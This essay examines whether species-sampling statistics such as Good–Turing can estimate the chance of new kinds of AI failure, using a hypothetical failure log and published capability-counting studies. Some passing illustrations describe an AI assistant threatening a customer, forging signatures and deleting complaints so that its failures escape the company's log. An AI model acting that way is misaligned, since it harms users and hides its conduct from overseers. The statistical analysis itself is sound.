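# Can Species-Sampling Models Ground Credences about Unprecedented AI Developments?

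## What is a novelty-sampling model, and what is it asked to do for AI?

A novelty-sampling model is a probability model that treats events as draws, sorts the draws into kinds, and gives the chance that the next draw will be of a kind not seen before. Statisticians more often call it a species-sampling model, after the textbook example of a naturalist who has trapped some animals in unfamiliar country and wants to know how likely the next trap is to hold a new species. The same arithmetic works for anything that can be sorted into kinds, and researchers now apply it to the outputs and errors of AI systems. It is harder to say whether the model can also justify a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) about unprecedented AI developments.

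The model exists because the older way of turning counts into probabilities cannot account for unanticipated outcomes. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, assumes t possible outcomes. If outcome j has turned up n_j times in N trials, the rule gives it probability (n_j + 1)/(N + t) on the next trial. Someone must therefore fix t by listing the possible outcomes before the counting starts. The probabilities on the list add up to exactly 1, which leaves no probability for any other outcome. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, distinguishes the more familiar problem of an event that we considered and judged to have probability zero from this one, in which we never considered the event at all. For example, a naturalist who expects crows and meets a giant panda has no earlier belief about pandas to revise.

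A longer list does not solve this problem. *Memo on the grain of truth problem* (2024), a forecaster's note, warns that attempts to list every hypothesis in advance tend to be either very messy or too abstract, and can still fail when the real event falls between two categories. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, imagines the scientists of 1930 listing the threats to humanity's survival over the next hundred years. They would have left out engineered pandemics, AI, and nuclear weapons (physicists discovered fission only in 1938).

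In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a simple remedy: add one more slot for "new species" and give it probability 1/(N + t + 1). He offered no real justification. In *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, Gale and Sampson criticize a similar-looking practice, adding small quantities to the counts so that unseen types don't get zero probability. They say it lacks principled justification and can give wildly inaccurate estimates. Two other rules have better foundations, and De Morgan's slot is a special case of one of them.

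### A log of failures

A hypothetical company runs an AI assistant and keeps a log of 200 failure reports. Its staff have sorted the reports into 60 kinds, of which 20 appear once, 20 appear twice and 20 appear seven times (20 + 40 + 140 = 200).

Each report is a draw. In other settings a draw may be an output, a test result or a public incident, as long as somebody recorded it as one event. A kind is a class of draws, the counterpart of a biological species, and a taxonomy is the rule that assigns every draw to a kind. The staff could have chosen another taxonomy, which would change the results below. A kind with exactly one report so far is a singleton, and f1 is the number of singletons, here 20.

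The quantity of interest is the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared, which equals the chance that report 201 will be of a new kind. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) and much of the literature call the remainder, the probability of the kinds already in the log, sample coverage. Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, so it has to be estimated from the counts and some judgements about where they came from.

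The main judgement is exchangeability, which means that the order of the draws carries no information. Someone who accepts it for this log considers the same 200 reports equally probable in any order. That would be hard to accept if the company had replaced the underlying model after report 100. A stronger judgement, partition exchangeability, adds that the names of the kinds carry no information either, so swapping the labels "leaked a password" and "invented a refund policy" throughout the log would not change the forecast. Before making either judgement, someone has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a frequency. Here it is the reports about one assistant, but it could have been only last month's reports or the reports about every assistant on the market.

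### Two rules for the next report

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass after n draws is f1/n. For the log, that is 20/200, or 10%. Good (1953) published the formula in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* and credited Alan Turing with suggesting it to him some years before.

The kinds in the log are evidence about the kinds outside it. Suppose somebody shuffles the 200 reports. The report that now comes last would be of a new kind only if none of the other 199 is of that kind, that is, only if it is a singleton. Twenty of the 200 reports are singletons, and each report is equally likely to come last, so the chance is 10%. The estimate uses the same chance for the 201st report.

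If a kind has probability p, the chance that n draws miss it and the next draw hits it is p(1 − p)^n. Summed over all kinds, this gives the expected missing mass after n draws. The chance that the kind appears exactly once in n + 1 draws is (n + 1)p(1 − p)^n, because the single appearance could fall in any of n + 1 places. Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n + 1 gives the expected share of singletons in n + 1 draws, which therefore equals the expected missing mass after n draws. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, states this identity for the continuations of a text. The identity is exact for independent draws from a fixed source, whatever the probabilities of the kinds. The estimate of missing mass is approximate because it uses the observed number of singletons instead of the expected number, and n instead of n + 1.

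The other rule is P(new) = θ/(n + θ), where the novelty parameter θ sets how readily new kinds appear. Zabell explains it with an urn that contains a black ball. Each turn, a ball is drawn at random. If it is black, it goes back with a ball of a new colour; if it is coloured, it goes back with another of the same colour. The colours stand for kinds. If no kinds are listed beforehand, the urn holds n coloured balls after n draws. When the black ball has weight θ and each coloured ball has weight 1, the chance of drawing the black ball next is θ/(n + θ). De Morgan's slot is the case θ = 1.

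With θ = 1 the log gives 1/201, about 0.5%. But θ = 1 suits this log badly. Under the rule, the expected number of kinds in 200 draws is the sum

θ/θ + θ/(θ + 1) + θ/(θ + 2) + … + θ/(θ + 199),

which comes to about 6 when θ = 1, and the staff found 60. The sum reaches 60 when θ is about 28.7. The chance of a new kind is then 28.7/228.7, about 13%.

| Rule | Information taken from the log | Arithmetic | Chance that report 201 is of a new kind |
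|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, with the 60 known kinds as the list | the count of each kind | nothing left over | 0% |
| Good–Turing | 20 singletons, 200 reports | 20/200 | 10% |
| θ rule, θ = 1 | 200 reports | 1/201 | 0.5% |
| θ rule, θ fitted | 60 kinds, 200 reports | 28.7/228.7 | 13% |

The Good–Turing and fitted θ estimates are close partly by luck, because Good–Turing depends on the number of singletons in the log and the fitted θ depends on the number of kinds. If the 200 reports had instead fallen into 40 kinds with two reports each and 20 kinds with six each, there would still be 60 kinds, so the θ rule would still give 13%. Good–Turing would give zero, because there would be no singletons.

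### Some new kind, or this one?

The 10% is the probability that report 201 will be of some kind absent from the log, not the probability of a particular new kind, such as the assistant forging a doctor's signature. All the unseen kinds share the 10%, and nothing in the log helps to divide it among them. If there are 50 of them, equally likely, each has a probability of 0.2%; if there are 5,000, each has 0.002%. Forging signatures may be among them, or it may be something the assistant cannot do.

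The estimate does put an upper limit on the probability of a named event that would count as a new kind, because that event cannot be more probable in the next report than all new kinds together. This limit applies per report, not per year. If the missing mass is 10%, the chance of at least one new kind among the next ten reports is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so calculating an annual figure requires knowing how many reports will arrive in a year.

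Alon Orlitsky, an engineer who has long worked on these estimators, made a similar distinction at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). He contrasted "large domain problems", such as which rare word comes next or which of thousands of cities terrorists will attack, with a single event that either happens or does not, such as a nuclear war next year. He thought predicting the single event was impossible. That may be too strong, as there are other ways to forecast a war, but it is true of Good–Turing, which pools many rare kinds and has nothing to pool when the question is about one.

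### What people want to know about AI

One thing people would like to forecast is a new capability, something no AI system has done before. The draws would be outputs or test results, and the kinds would be abilities. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) studies a narrow version of this problem, how many theorems language models know. It descends from a well-known study of Shakespeare's vocabulary, which, according to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), found the models consistent with his knowing at least 35,000 words beyond those in his surviving works. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tracks f1/n during repeated sampling from language models, and treats a fall towards zero as a sign that the samplers have exhausted what they can produce. In each case the estimate concerns a repertoire that already exists, as Shakespeare's unused words did when he wrote the plays.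 Taking a larger sample from this year's model would not reveal an ability that first appears in next year's.

A new failure mode is the case closest to the invented log. Dietterich (2024), in a talk on AI in open worlds, lists unknown failure modes among the things to expect with any deployed system. Existing applications address a slightly different problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the singleton rate to put a lower bound on a language model's errors about arbitrary facts: if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This result is substantive, but the unseen things in it are birthdays, and the failure mode, confident invention, is already familiar.

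In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) use f1/n to estimate the chance that a deployed system meets a state absent from its data. They acknowledge that someone must first define the states, which play the role of species. Their headline figure, about 95% for both wearable sensors and hospital admissions, covers all states with fewer than five examples. They compute it from each state's observed share of the sample, which is zero for a state that never occurred, so the figure does not estimate the chance of meeting an unseen state.

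Another case is a new kind of catastrophe. Ord puts the chance that an unforeseen human-made risk destroys humanity's long-term prospects within a century at 1 in 30. In a 2015 report, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave 0.1% for "unknown consequences", less than a thirtieth of Ord's figure. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* compares the two figures and finds almost no other published research on the question. A method that could settle the matter by counting would be very welcome, but there is disagreement about what to count. The philosopher William MacAskill starts from a low base rate of such catastrophes over history, while the essay on unknown risks rejects most of human history as a reference class because today's technology and globalisation have no parallel in it.

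Another obstacle is that f1/n does not account for severity. It counts a new kind of formatting error the same as a new kind of lethal accident, so we can't infer the chance of disaster from a 10% chance of novelty. Pal and colleagues offer a version of their measure that weights each state by its risk, but assigning those weights requires a list of states, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

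### When is a credence grounded?

Any of these rules will produce a number from a log, but grounding a credence means justifying it by a method that is coherent, has a track record on comparable cases, and gives similar results under equally defensible choices.

Coherence means that the credences fit together as probabilities. The raw frequencies of the 60 known kinds already add up to 100%, so adding 10% for new kinds makes 110%, and the shares of the known kinds must be reduced. Good gives a companion formula for this, which assigns all the kinds seen r times a joint probability of (r + 1)f_(r+1)/n, where f_(r+1) is the number of kinds seen r + 1 times. Applied to the raw counts in the log, the formula gives zero to the kinds seen seven times, because no kind appears eight times. That is implausible, and Good advises smoothing the counts first, so that the estimates respect the axioms of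 probability and any firm judgements the user will not give up. The θ rule needs no smoothing, because it gives a kind with n_j reports a probability of n_j/(n + θ), and the total, including the share for new kinds, is already 1.

A method has a track record if its past forecasts came true about as often as their probabilities implied. The usual standard is the statistician A. P. Dawid's notion of calibration. Kalai and colleagues restate it with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about a fraction t of the days when she gives a chance t of rain. The company could check its log in the same way, by recording f1/n before each report arrives and then checking whether a new kind followed about a tenth of the 10% forecasts. There is at least one encouraging case for rare human events. Orlitsky told the National Academies workshop that he and his students had used one year's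 terrorist incidents to predict the next year's in cities with few or none, and that the predictions tracked the outcomes well. Their data covered more than 50,000 events in some 12,000 cities. This success may not carry over to AI, because the cities were known in advance, even those with no attacks, while a new kind of AI development may not be.

Good anticipated the test of stability under defensible choices when he suggested smoothing the same data two or three times, "possibly by different people", to learn how reliable the estimates are. The test does not require every possible choice to give the same answer. The θ rule gives 0.5% with θ = 1 and 13% with the fitted θ, but θ = 1 implies about six kinds where the log has 60, so the 0.5% is less defensible and the gap does not count against the method. Good–Turing's 10% and the fitted rule's 13% are the figures to compare, and they are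 close enough for most purposes. However, both take the staff's sorting into 60 kinds as given, and two careful people sorting the same 200 reports might not arrive at 60.

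## What is the case for trusting such a model?

Someone can accept the staff's sorting of the 200 reports into 60 kinds and still doubt the estimate of 10% or 13%. Defenders of novelty-sampling models give a philosophical argument about what a coherent person can believe when nobody has listed the kinds, and a statistical argument about how far the Good–Turing estimate can be from the true value. A cruder argument is that anyone who declines to model novelty has in effect given it probability zero.

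### Beliefs about kinds without names

Zabell's philosophical argument starts from De Morgan's rule, which adds an extra slot for "new species". De Morgan left it unclear whether any assignment of probabilities to whole sequences of draws agreed with his rule. The urn with the black ball, which Zabell calls the mutator, shows that one does, because anyone could build the urn and its draws would have exactly the chances De Morgan's rule gives. But people could invent urns for any number of arbitrary rules, and Zabell wanted to know whether De Morgan's was special.

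Nobody can assign probabilities in advance to outcomes they have not thought of, so Zabell assigns them to the pattern of repetitions instead. Suppose reports 1, 3 and 5 of the company's first six are of one kind, reports 2 and 6 of another, and report 4 of a third. The staff could have given that pattern a probability before the first report came in, without any idea of what would go wrong. They only need to be able to tell whether two reports are of the same kind. According to Zabell, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already seen that a relation like "same kind as" might be enough, but put the idea aside as too complicated for the inductive logic of his day.

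Mathematicians call such a pattern a partition because it divides the numbers 1 to 6 into groups. Someone who knows nothing about the kinds and thinks the order is irrelevant should give the same probability to any two partitions with the same group sizes. The pattern above has groups of three, two and one, so it is as probable as one in which reports 1 to 3 match, reports 4 and 5 match, and report 6 stands alone. This rule is partition exchangeability, stated in a form that doesn't require a list of kinds.

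In 1978 the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman proved a theorem about all beliefs with this symmetry. It uses a paintbox in which colour 1 has probability p₁, colour 2 has probability p₂, and so on in descending order. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder, p₀, is the probability of a one-off shade that never recurs. Each report gets a colour independently at random, and two reports are of the same kind if their colours match. Kingman proved that every exchangeable random partition (one with this symmetry for samples of every size) is a mixture of these paintbox processes. So a person with symmetric beliefs must reason as if the reports were independent draws from one fixed distribution that she does not know, with her credence spread over the candidates. Her opinions are about how common the most common kind is, how common the next one is, and so on, and she can hold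 them without naming any of the kinds.

Getting from there to θ/(n + θ) requires choosing a particular mixture. The logician W. E. Johnson's rule for t listed kinds gives kind j the probability (n_j + α)/(n + tα), where α is the weight each kind has before any draws. Kingman let the number of kinds grow without limit while shrinking α so that tα approached a fixed number θ. A kind that has already appeared then has probability n_j/(n + θ). If k kinds have appeared, the other t − k have a joint probability of (t − k)α/(n + tα), which tends to θ/(n + θ). The unseen kinds together therefore keep a positive probability, even though the probability of any particular one tends to zero. With θ = 1 and no kinds listed beforehand, this is De Morgan's rule, which Zabell therefore concludes was "far from arbitrary".

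This shows that coherent probabilities for the unimagined are possible, and that anyone who is symmetrically ignorant must hold them in Kingman's form. The form is more restrictive than it looks, because in a paintbox process that runs forever, a kind that has appeared once either never returns or returns infinitely often. So a failure that occurs five times and then stops for good, because an engineer repaired it, has probability zero.

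### What symmetry leaves open

The argument does not determine θ. With θ = 1, the chance that the first three reports are all of different kinds is 1/2 × 1/3, or about 17%. With θ = 10, it is 10/11 × 10/12, or about 76%. Both values of θ give coherent beliefs about the assistant, but very different ones.

The choice of mixture is open too. Zabell remarks that any restriction beyond symmetry between kinds involves at least an implicit assumption about the kinds. He is objecting to Johnson's assumption that the chance of a kind depends only on its own count and the total. Suppose we know that a die favours one face and that the other five are equally likely. In 100 throws, face 1 comes up 20 times and every other face 16 times, so we guess that face 1 is favoured and estimate its probability at about 0.2. If instead face 1 comes up 20 times and face 2 comes up 40 times in 100 throws, face 2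 must be the favoured one, and our estimate for face 1 falls to 0.12. The count for face 1 and the total are the same in both cases, so the estimate must also depend on the counts of the other faces.

The θ rule has the feature that Zabell criticizes in Johnson, since n_j/(n + θ) also ignores how the other reports are distributed. This can matter, as it does for the log. With the fitted θ of 28.7, we would expect 200 reports to include about 25 kinds seen once, 11 seen twice and fewer than two seen seven times. The log has 20 kinds in each of these groups. Someone could therefore accept partition exchangeability for this log and still reject the θ rule because it fits badly.

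Under the θ rule, the chance of a new kind also falls toward zero. With θ = 28.7, it is down to 0.3% after 10,000 reports. Kingman's theorem doesn't require this. If p₀ is 5%, the chance of a new kind never drops below 5%, however long the log. Zabell mentions a model Theo Kuipers proposed in 1973 in which the rate of new kinds does not tend to zero. Anyone who chooses between these models is assuming an answer to the factual question of whether AI systems will run out of new ways to fail.

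It is also doubtful that anyone should be symmetrically ignorant about AI. Suppose report 1 describes a misread date and report 2 describes the assistant threatening a customer. Symmetry requires that report 3 be as likely to describe another threat as another misread date. Hardly anyone who has used such a system would agree. A defender could fairly reply that the symmetry describes our beliefs before we read the reports, but a forecaster who still uses only the pattern of repetitions after reading them ignores most of what she knows.

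Zabell describes species sampling as one "special instance" of the wider problem of unanticipated knowledge. The naturalist knows that the next trap will hold an animal, and she can tell whether she has already caught its species. A surprise in AI might not fit this pattern. If the assistant learned to delete complaints, for example, its worst failure would never appear in the log as report 201. Zabell sees no obvious way to handle the general problem other than starting from scratch, and Kingman's theorem does not change that.

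### How far wrong can the estimate be?

The statistical argument makes no appeal to ignorance. Kalai and colleagues restate a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz published in 2003. Let M be the missing mass, GT the Good–Turing estimate, N the number of draws and γ the acceptable chance of error. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ,

|M − GT| ≤ 1/N + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/N).

The 1/N term allows for the estimate's small bias, and the square-root term allows for an unlucky sample. The proof relies partly on the fact that changing one draw changes the number of singletons by at most two, and so moves the estimate by at most 2/N. The guarantee holds for any number of kinds with any probabilities, as long as the draws are independent and come from one fixed distribution.

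The bound also applies to the symmetric beliefs in the philosophical argument. A paintbox process consists of independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the bound holds for every paintbox and therefore for every mixture of them. Before the first of 1,000 reports arrives, anyone with symmetric beliefs must be at least 95% confident that the estimate will be within 16 percentage points of the truth.

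A margin of sixteen points is already fairly wide, and with only 200 reports in the log, the margin at 95% confidence is 36 points. The guarantee is then only that the missing mass lies between 0% and 46%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 draws.

The guaranteed margins are wide partly because of the method of proof. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of Good–Turing between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, and proves that no estimator can have a worst-case error below 1/(4n). The square roots of these figures, expressed in percentage points, are typical errors, and they are much smaller than the guaranteed margins.

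| Draws | Guaranteed margin at 95% | Good–Turing, worst-case typical error | Least worst-case typical error for any estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 points | 7.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 36 points | 5.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 16 points | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 5.1 points | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |

Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the 0.617/n gives a 95% margin of roughly 25 points for the log, which is narrower than 36 but still wide. The last column matters more because it gives a limit that applies to every estimator. With 200 reports and no assumptions about the kinds, none can guarantee a typical error below 3.5 points.

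*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) compares several tighter but approximate intervals. For a log like this one, it recommends f1/n plus or minus 1.96·√(f1 + 2f2)/n, where f2 is the number of kinds seen twice. That gives an estimate of 10% with an interval from 2.4% to 17.6%, which includes the fitted θ rule's 13%. In simulations, such intervals often contained the true value about 95% of the time, though for some distributions only with large samples. The newest guaranteed interval in the comparison, from 2024, runs from 0% to 100% for this log.

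Chang and colleagues also tested the approximate interval on real data. They randomly split the singer Ariana Grande's tweets into two parts and used one to predict how many words in the other would be unfamiliar, then did the same with the comedian Jimmy Fallon's. The predictions mostly held up for words already seen, but there were more never-seen words than predicted. The researchers suspect that some topics are in fashion so briefly that they come up in only one tweet. Whatever the cause, words in a tweet come in clusters, so they are not independent draws. Forty complaints about one faulty update are not independent draws either.

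A safety team might not need an accurate estimate if it had a reliable upper bound, but f1/n is an upper bound only on average. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends it to software developers as a cautious upper bound to use when deciding whether to release. In the paper's own simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averages 29.3% and the true missing mass averages 27.7%, but the estimate is below the true value in 47% of samples.

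Small probabilities also require more precise estimates. An error of one percentage point matters little if the missing mass is 30%, but if it is 0.01%, the error is a hundred times the true value. For dangerous failures, we usually care about probabilities that small. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that the estimate's relative error does not always shrink to zero, even with unlimited draws. Ensuring that it does requires assumptions about how the probabilities of rare kinds tail off, and these are hard to check because the rare kinds are the ones we haven't seen.

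The guarantee also extends to part of the log if the staff choose that part in advance. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, study an estimate that counts only the singletons inside some region of interest. If the staff had decided beforehand to track security failures, this would estimate the chance of a new kind of security failure with an error that shrinks at the usual rate. If they read the log first, notice an odd cluster and draw the region around it, the estimate can be badly wrong. It remains accurate if they choose from a sufficiently simple set of regions, or if they test the region on fresh reports.

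One result is useful despite the wide margins. *CITE* (2026), a paper on when to stop asking a language model the same question, bounds the probability of each unseen kind without estimating their total probability. A kind with probability at least u goes unseen in n draws with probability at most (1 − u)^n, and there can be at most 1/u such kinds, so the chance of missing any of them is at most (1 − u)^n/u. For the log, this bound falls to 5% when u is about 3.2%, so we can be 95% confident that no single unseen kind accounts for more than about 3.2% of reports. If the missing mass is 10%, at least four kinds must then share it. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) also focuses on the most common unseen kind instead of the total, which may be more useful to a company deciding whether to keep testing.

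### Is the alternative zero?

Even with margins this wide, the company has a reason to forecast new kinds, because saying nothing amounts to a forecast of zero, the worst one available. Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Besting Good—Turing* that raw frequencies give zero probability to everything absent from the sample. They score estimates by a standard measure of error in which a zero for something that can happen incurs an infinite penalty. A Bayesian has a related reason to avoid zeros, since the ordinary rule for updating can't raise a probability of zero, whatever the evidence.

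The argument counts against anyone who publishes a complete table, such as a list of the 60 known kinds with shares that add up to 100%. It also counts against a safety assessment that adds up the risks of the listed hazards and presents the total as the risk of the whole system. The assessor can fix this by calling the total a lower bound or adding an entry for unlisted hazards.

The argument does not work against somebody who declines to give a single number for the chance of a new kind. The company could state how often each known kind turns up among reports of known kinds, which implies nothing about how often new kinds turn up. It could say that the chance of a new kind is between 2% and 18%, and some philosophers would represent its state of belief by that whole range. Its behaviour need not show that it puts the chance at zero either. Suppose that preparing for an unfamiliar failure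 costs £1,000 per report and saves £5,000 if one occurs. Preparing pays only when the chance of a new kind is above 20%, so a company that doesn't prepare may well believe the chance is 15%.

Zabell's distinction between judging an event impossible and never having considered it also weakens the zero argument. Staff who have never thought of forged signatures have no belief about them. But they do know that something new might turn up, and once they have considered that general possibility, they can't claim to have no belief about it. The argument therefore still shows that a company that has to decide about new kinds should give them some weight.

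It doesn't determine how far above zero the company's probability should be, since De Morgan's 0.5% and 13% both meet that requirement. The Good–Turing estimate can also be zero, as it was for the earlier variant of the log without singletons. Han and colleagues describe a common repair, which adds one to the singleton count and would give that log an estimate of about 0.5%. Their own estimator distributes probability more accurately than Good–Turing, both in theory and in tests on English text and census surnames, but they assume a known list of possible outcomes, which the company lacks.

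The estimate of zero does not mean that new kinds are impossible. For that variant, with its 40 kinds seen twice, the approximate interval from Chang and colleagues runs from 0% to 8.8%. A statistician who reports that range has modelled novelty without settling on one number.

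## What happens when one AI system is sampled many times?

Conditions for a novelty-sampling model are best when one person controls the whole process and asks one AI model the same question thousands of times, in separate sessions with the prompt and settings fixed. The answers are then independent draws from a fixed distribution, as the guarantees for Good–Turing require. The same can't be assumed of the company's log, because its reports may come in clusters and the company may update its assistant. If the approach failed under the controlled conditions, there would be little point in trying it on harder cases.

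### Counting the theorems a model can name

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* applies a method called KnowSum to nine language models. The researchers asked each model 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems, including rare ones. They looked up every answer in Wikipedia and two mathematical databases and discarded any they could not find. They merged answers that led to the same page, so "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem" counted as one theorem. Next they counted how many theorems had come up once, how many twice, and so on. From those counts they estimated how many new theorems would appear in 100 times as many further answers, or three million more lists. They added this estimate to the number of theorems already seen to get the estimated total.

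A second, wider count also accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar results.

| Model | Theorems seen | Theorems, estimated total | All results seen | All results, estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 974 | 2,410 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,266 | 1,703 |
| Llama 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,289 | 2,645 |
| Llama 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,717 | 2,640 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 1,313 | 2,481 |
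| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 663 | 1,385 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 147 | 293 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 162 | 203 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 122 | 478 |

Newer models have since superseded all nine, so the table is now mainly useful as a test of the method.

The models repeat themselves a great deal. ChatGPT-4o named the Pythagorean theorem 29,848 times in 30,000 lists. The published tallies imply that about 535,000 of its answers passed the check and that at most 974 of those were theorems it named only once. The Good–Turing estimate therefore puts the chance that its next accepted answer is new below 0.2%. This is consistent with KnowSum's estimate of 487 more theorems, because those would be spread over three million lists.

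The estimates also change the ranking, since ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems but ChatGPT-4o has the higher estimated total. The researchers find this plausible because ChatGPT-4o had more training data, which is a reason to expect the result but not a test of it. The samples also differ in size more than the design suggests. Only about 17,000 of Mistral's answers passed the check, and Claude's tallies look like those of roughly 5,000 lists, not 30,000.

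### How far ahead can the counts reach?

Good–Turing gives the chance that the next draw is new. KnowSum needs the number of new kinds in a much larger second sample, and its estimate builds on a formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956. Suppose a kind turns up λ times on average in a sample of the present size. The chance that it is missing from the first sample and present in a second one, x times as large, is

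e^(−λ)·(1 − e^(−xλ)) = e^(−λ)·(xλ − x²λ²/2 + x³λ³/6 − …).

Since e^(−λ)·λ^s/s! is the chance that the kind appears exactly s times in the first sample, we can add up over all kinds and replace expected counts with observed ones. If f_s is the number of kinds seen s times, the estimated number of new kinds is

x·f1 − x²·f2 + x³·f3 − …

For the company's log and another 200 reports, x is 1, and the formula gives 20 − 20 + 20 = 20 new kinds (the last 20 is the number of kinds seen seven times). *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) derives an approximate prediction interval for forecasts of this length, which here runs from about 2 to 38. For another 400 reports, x is 2, and the formula gives 40 − 80 + 2,560 = 2,520 new kinds, which is impossible in 400 reports. The last term raises x to the seventh power, which magnifies the accident that 20 kinds appeared seven times.

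KnowSum reduces this problem by shrinking the later terms. It multiplies the term for kinds seen s times by the chance of at least s heads in K tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(x + 1). The researchers choose K from 6, 8 and 10 by checking which predicts best on data they set aside. Applied to the log at x = 2, these values of K give −15, −19 and +18 new kinds, respectively. The log is small and uneven, and hundreds of thousands of answers would give much steadier estimates, but a sample can hold too little information for a reliable estimate even at x = 2.

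The researchers tested their forecasts by shuffling the answers and using a half, a third or a quarter of them to predict how many theorems would appear only in the rest. Over 100 repetitions, the predictions closely matched the actual counts. This supports forecasts up to three times the size of the sample, but the totals in the table use a factor of 100. The same data would have allowed a much harder test, such as predicting 29,700 lists from the other 300.

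Such forecasts also have a proven limit. In 2016 Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu studied the worst-case error of smoothed estimators like KnowSum's, scaled to the size of the second sample. As Eriksson summarizes their result, this error shrinks like n^(−1/x), where n is the number of draws, and no other estimator can do better than n^(−c/x) for some constant c. The factor x that a sample can support therefore grows only with the logarithm of n, so doubling x with the same guarantee requires squaring n. The natural logarithm of 600,000 is about 13. Nobody knows the constant, so 13 is only a rough cut-off, but a factor of 100 is far beyond anything the theory covers.

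A defender of KnowSum could reasonably reply that this worst case assumes vast numbers of very rare kinds, and that theorems are not like that. The reference databases hold only 2,558 entries with "theorem" in the name, and the good results at factors of 1 to 3 support the reply. But it relies on an assumption about rare theorems instead of a guarantee, and the sample provides the least information about those theorems.

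The researchers also justify choosing 100 by noting that the estimates level off at a factor of about 80. But the formula would level off whatever the data. With K = 8, each singleton adds 7.57 to the estimate at x = 80 and 7.65 at x = 100, and can never add more than 8. The weights on the other counts level off too, so the plateau isn't evidence that a model is running out of theorems.

The formula can badly underestimate how many new answers will come from a source that never repeats itself. In another experiment, the researchers asked each model 1,000 times for a possible use of language models and set K to 6. If all 1,000 answers had been different, the formula would have predicted about 5,800 new ones in the next 100,000, whereas an inexhaustible source would produce 100,000. Most of the models appeared to have shown about 23% of their range in this experiment and in a similar one about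 dream jobs. The researchers interpret this shared figure as a common tendency of language models, but the formula may explain much of it.

Three of the 18 pairs of published totals are impossible because the total for a category is smaller than the total for one of its subcategories. DeepSeek-V3 supposedly knows 241 theorems, but only 203 theorems, lemmas, laws and other results combined. The corresponding totals for Gemini are 515 and 478. In the disease results, Mistral's totals are 1,723 for diseases of particular parts of the body and 1,276 for diseases of every sort.

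Forecasting further requires an assumption about the rare kinds. Eriksson, like earlier work, assumes a power law, under which the number of kinds with probability above p grows like p^(−α) as p shrinks. He estimates α as the share of known kinds that are singletons, which is 20/60 for the log. The forecast is then 60·((1 + x)^(1/3) − 1) new kinds. The θ rule is another assumption about the rare kinds.

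| Rule applied to the log | New kinds in the next 200 reports | New kinds in the next 20,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Toulmin | 20 | about 2,000,000,000,000,000 |
| θ rule, θ fitted | 18 | 129 |
| Power law | 16 | 219 |

The three rules make nearly the same predictions for the next 200 reports. For the next 20,000, one rule's prediction is absurd and the other two differ by 70%, and the log contains little evidence for choosing between them.

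When KnowSum samples theorems in lists of twenty, the theorems within a list are not independent draws, because a model that has just listed Fermat's last theorem usually won't list it again. Eriksson compares this to buying trading cards, where the packs are independent of each other but the cards inside a pack are not. He proves that if the size of the packs is limited, estimators like KnowSum still improve with more data at the same rate as they would with independent draws, though the errors can be larger.

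### Ten answers to one question

Few users will ask a model the same question 30,000 times. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) use ten answers per question. They group the answers by meaning and estimate how many different meanings the model could produce, including any that the ten answers missed. If n answers contain k meanings, f1 of which appear only once, Good–Turing leads to an estimate of k·n/(n − f1). With four meanings in ten answers, two of them seen once, the estimate is 4 × 10/8 = 5.

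That formula divides by zero when all ten answers differ, so the researchers combine it with a second measure, computed from how strongly the answers imply one another.

Nobody knows the true number of meanings, so McCabe and colleagues could not check the estimate directly. They used it to correct semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread, and compared the result from ten answers with the entropy of 100 answers. The corrected figure had a lower average squared error than the two alternatives in all 20 combinations of five models and four sets of questions. For Mistral on biomedical questions, for example, it cut the error from 2.04 to 0.73.

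This checks the estimates against further draws, and it extrapolates further than KnowSum's check, from 10 answers to 100. The task is also easier, because a very rare meaning hardly changes the entropy, while KnowSum gives a theorem named once in a million lists the same weight as any other. The researchers acknowledge that entropy from a limited sample tends to be too low, so the figure from 100 answers probably has some of the same bias as the figures it is used to check.

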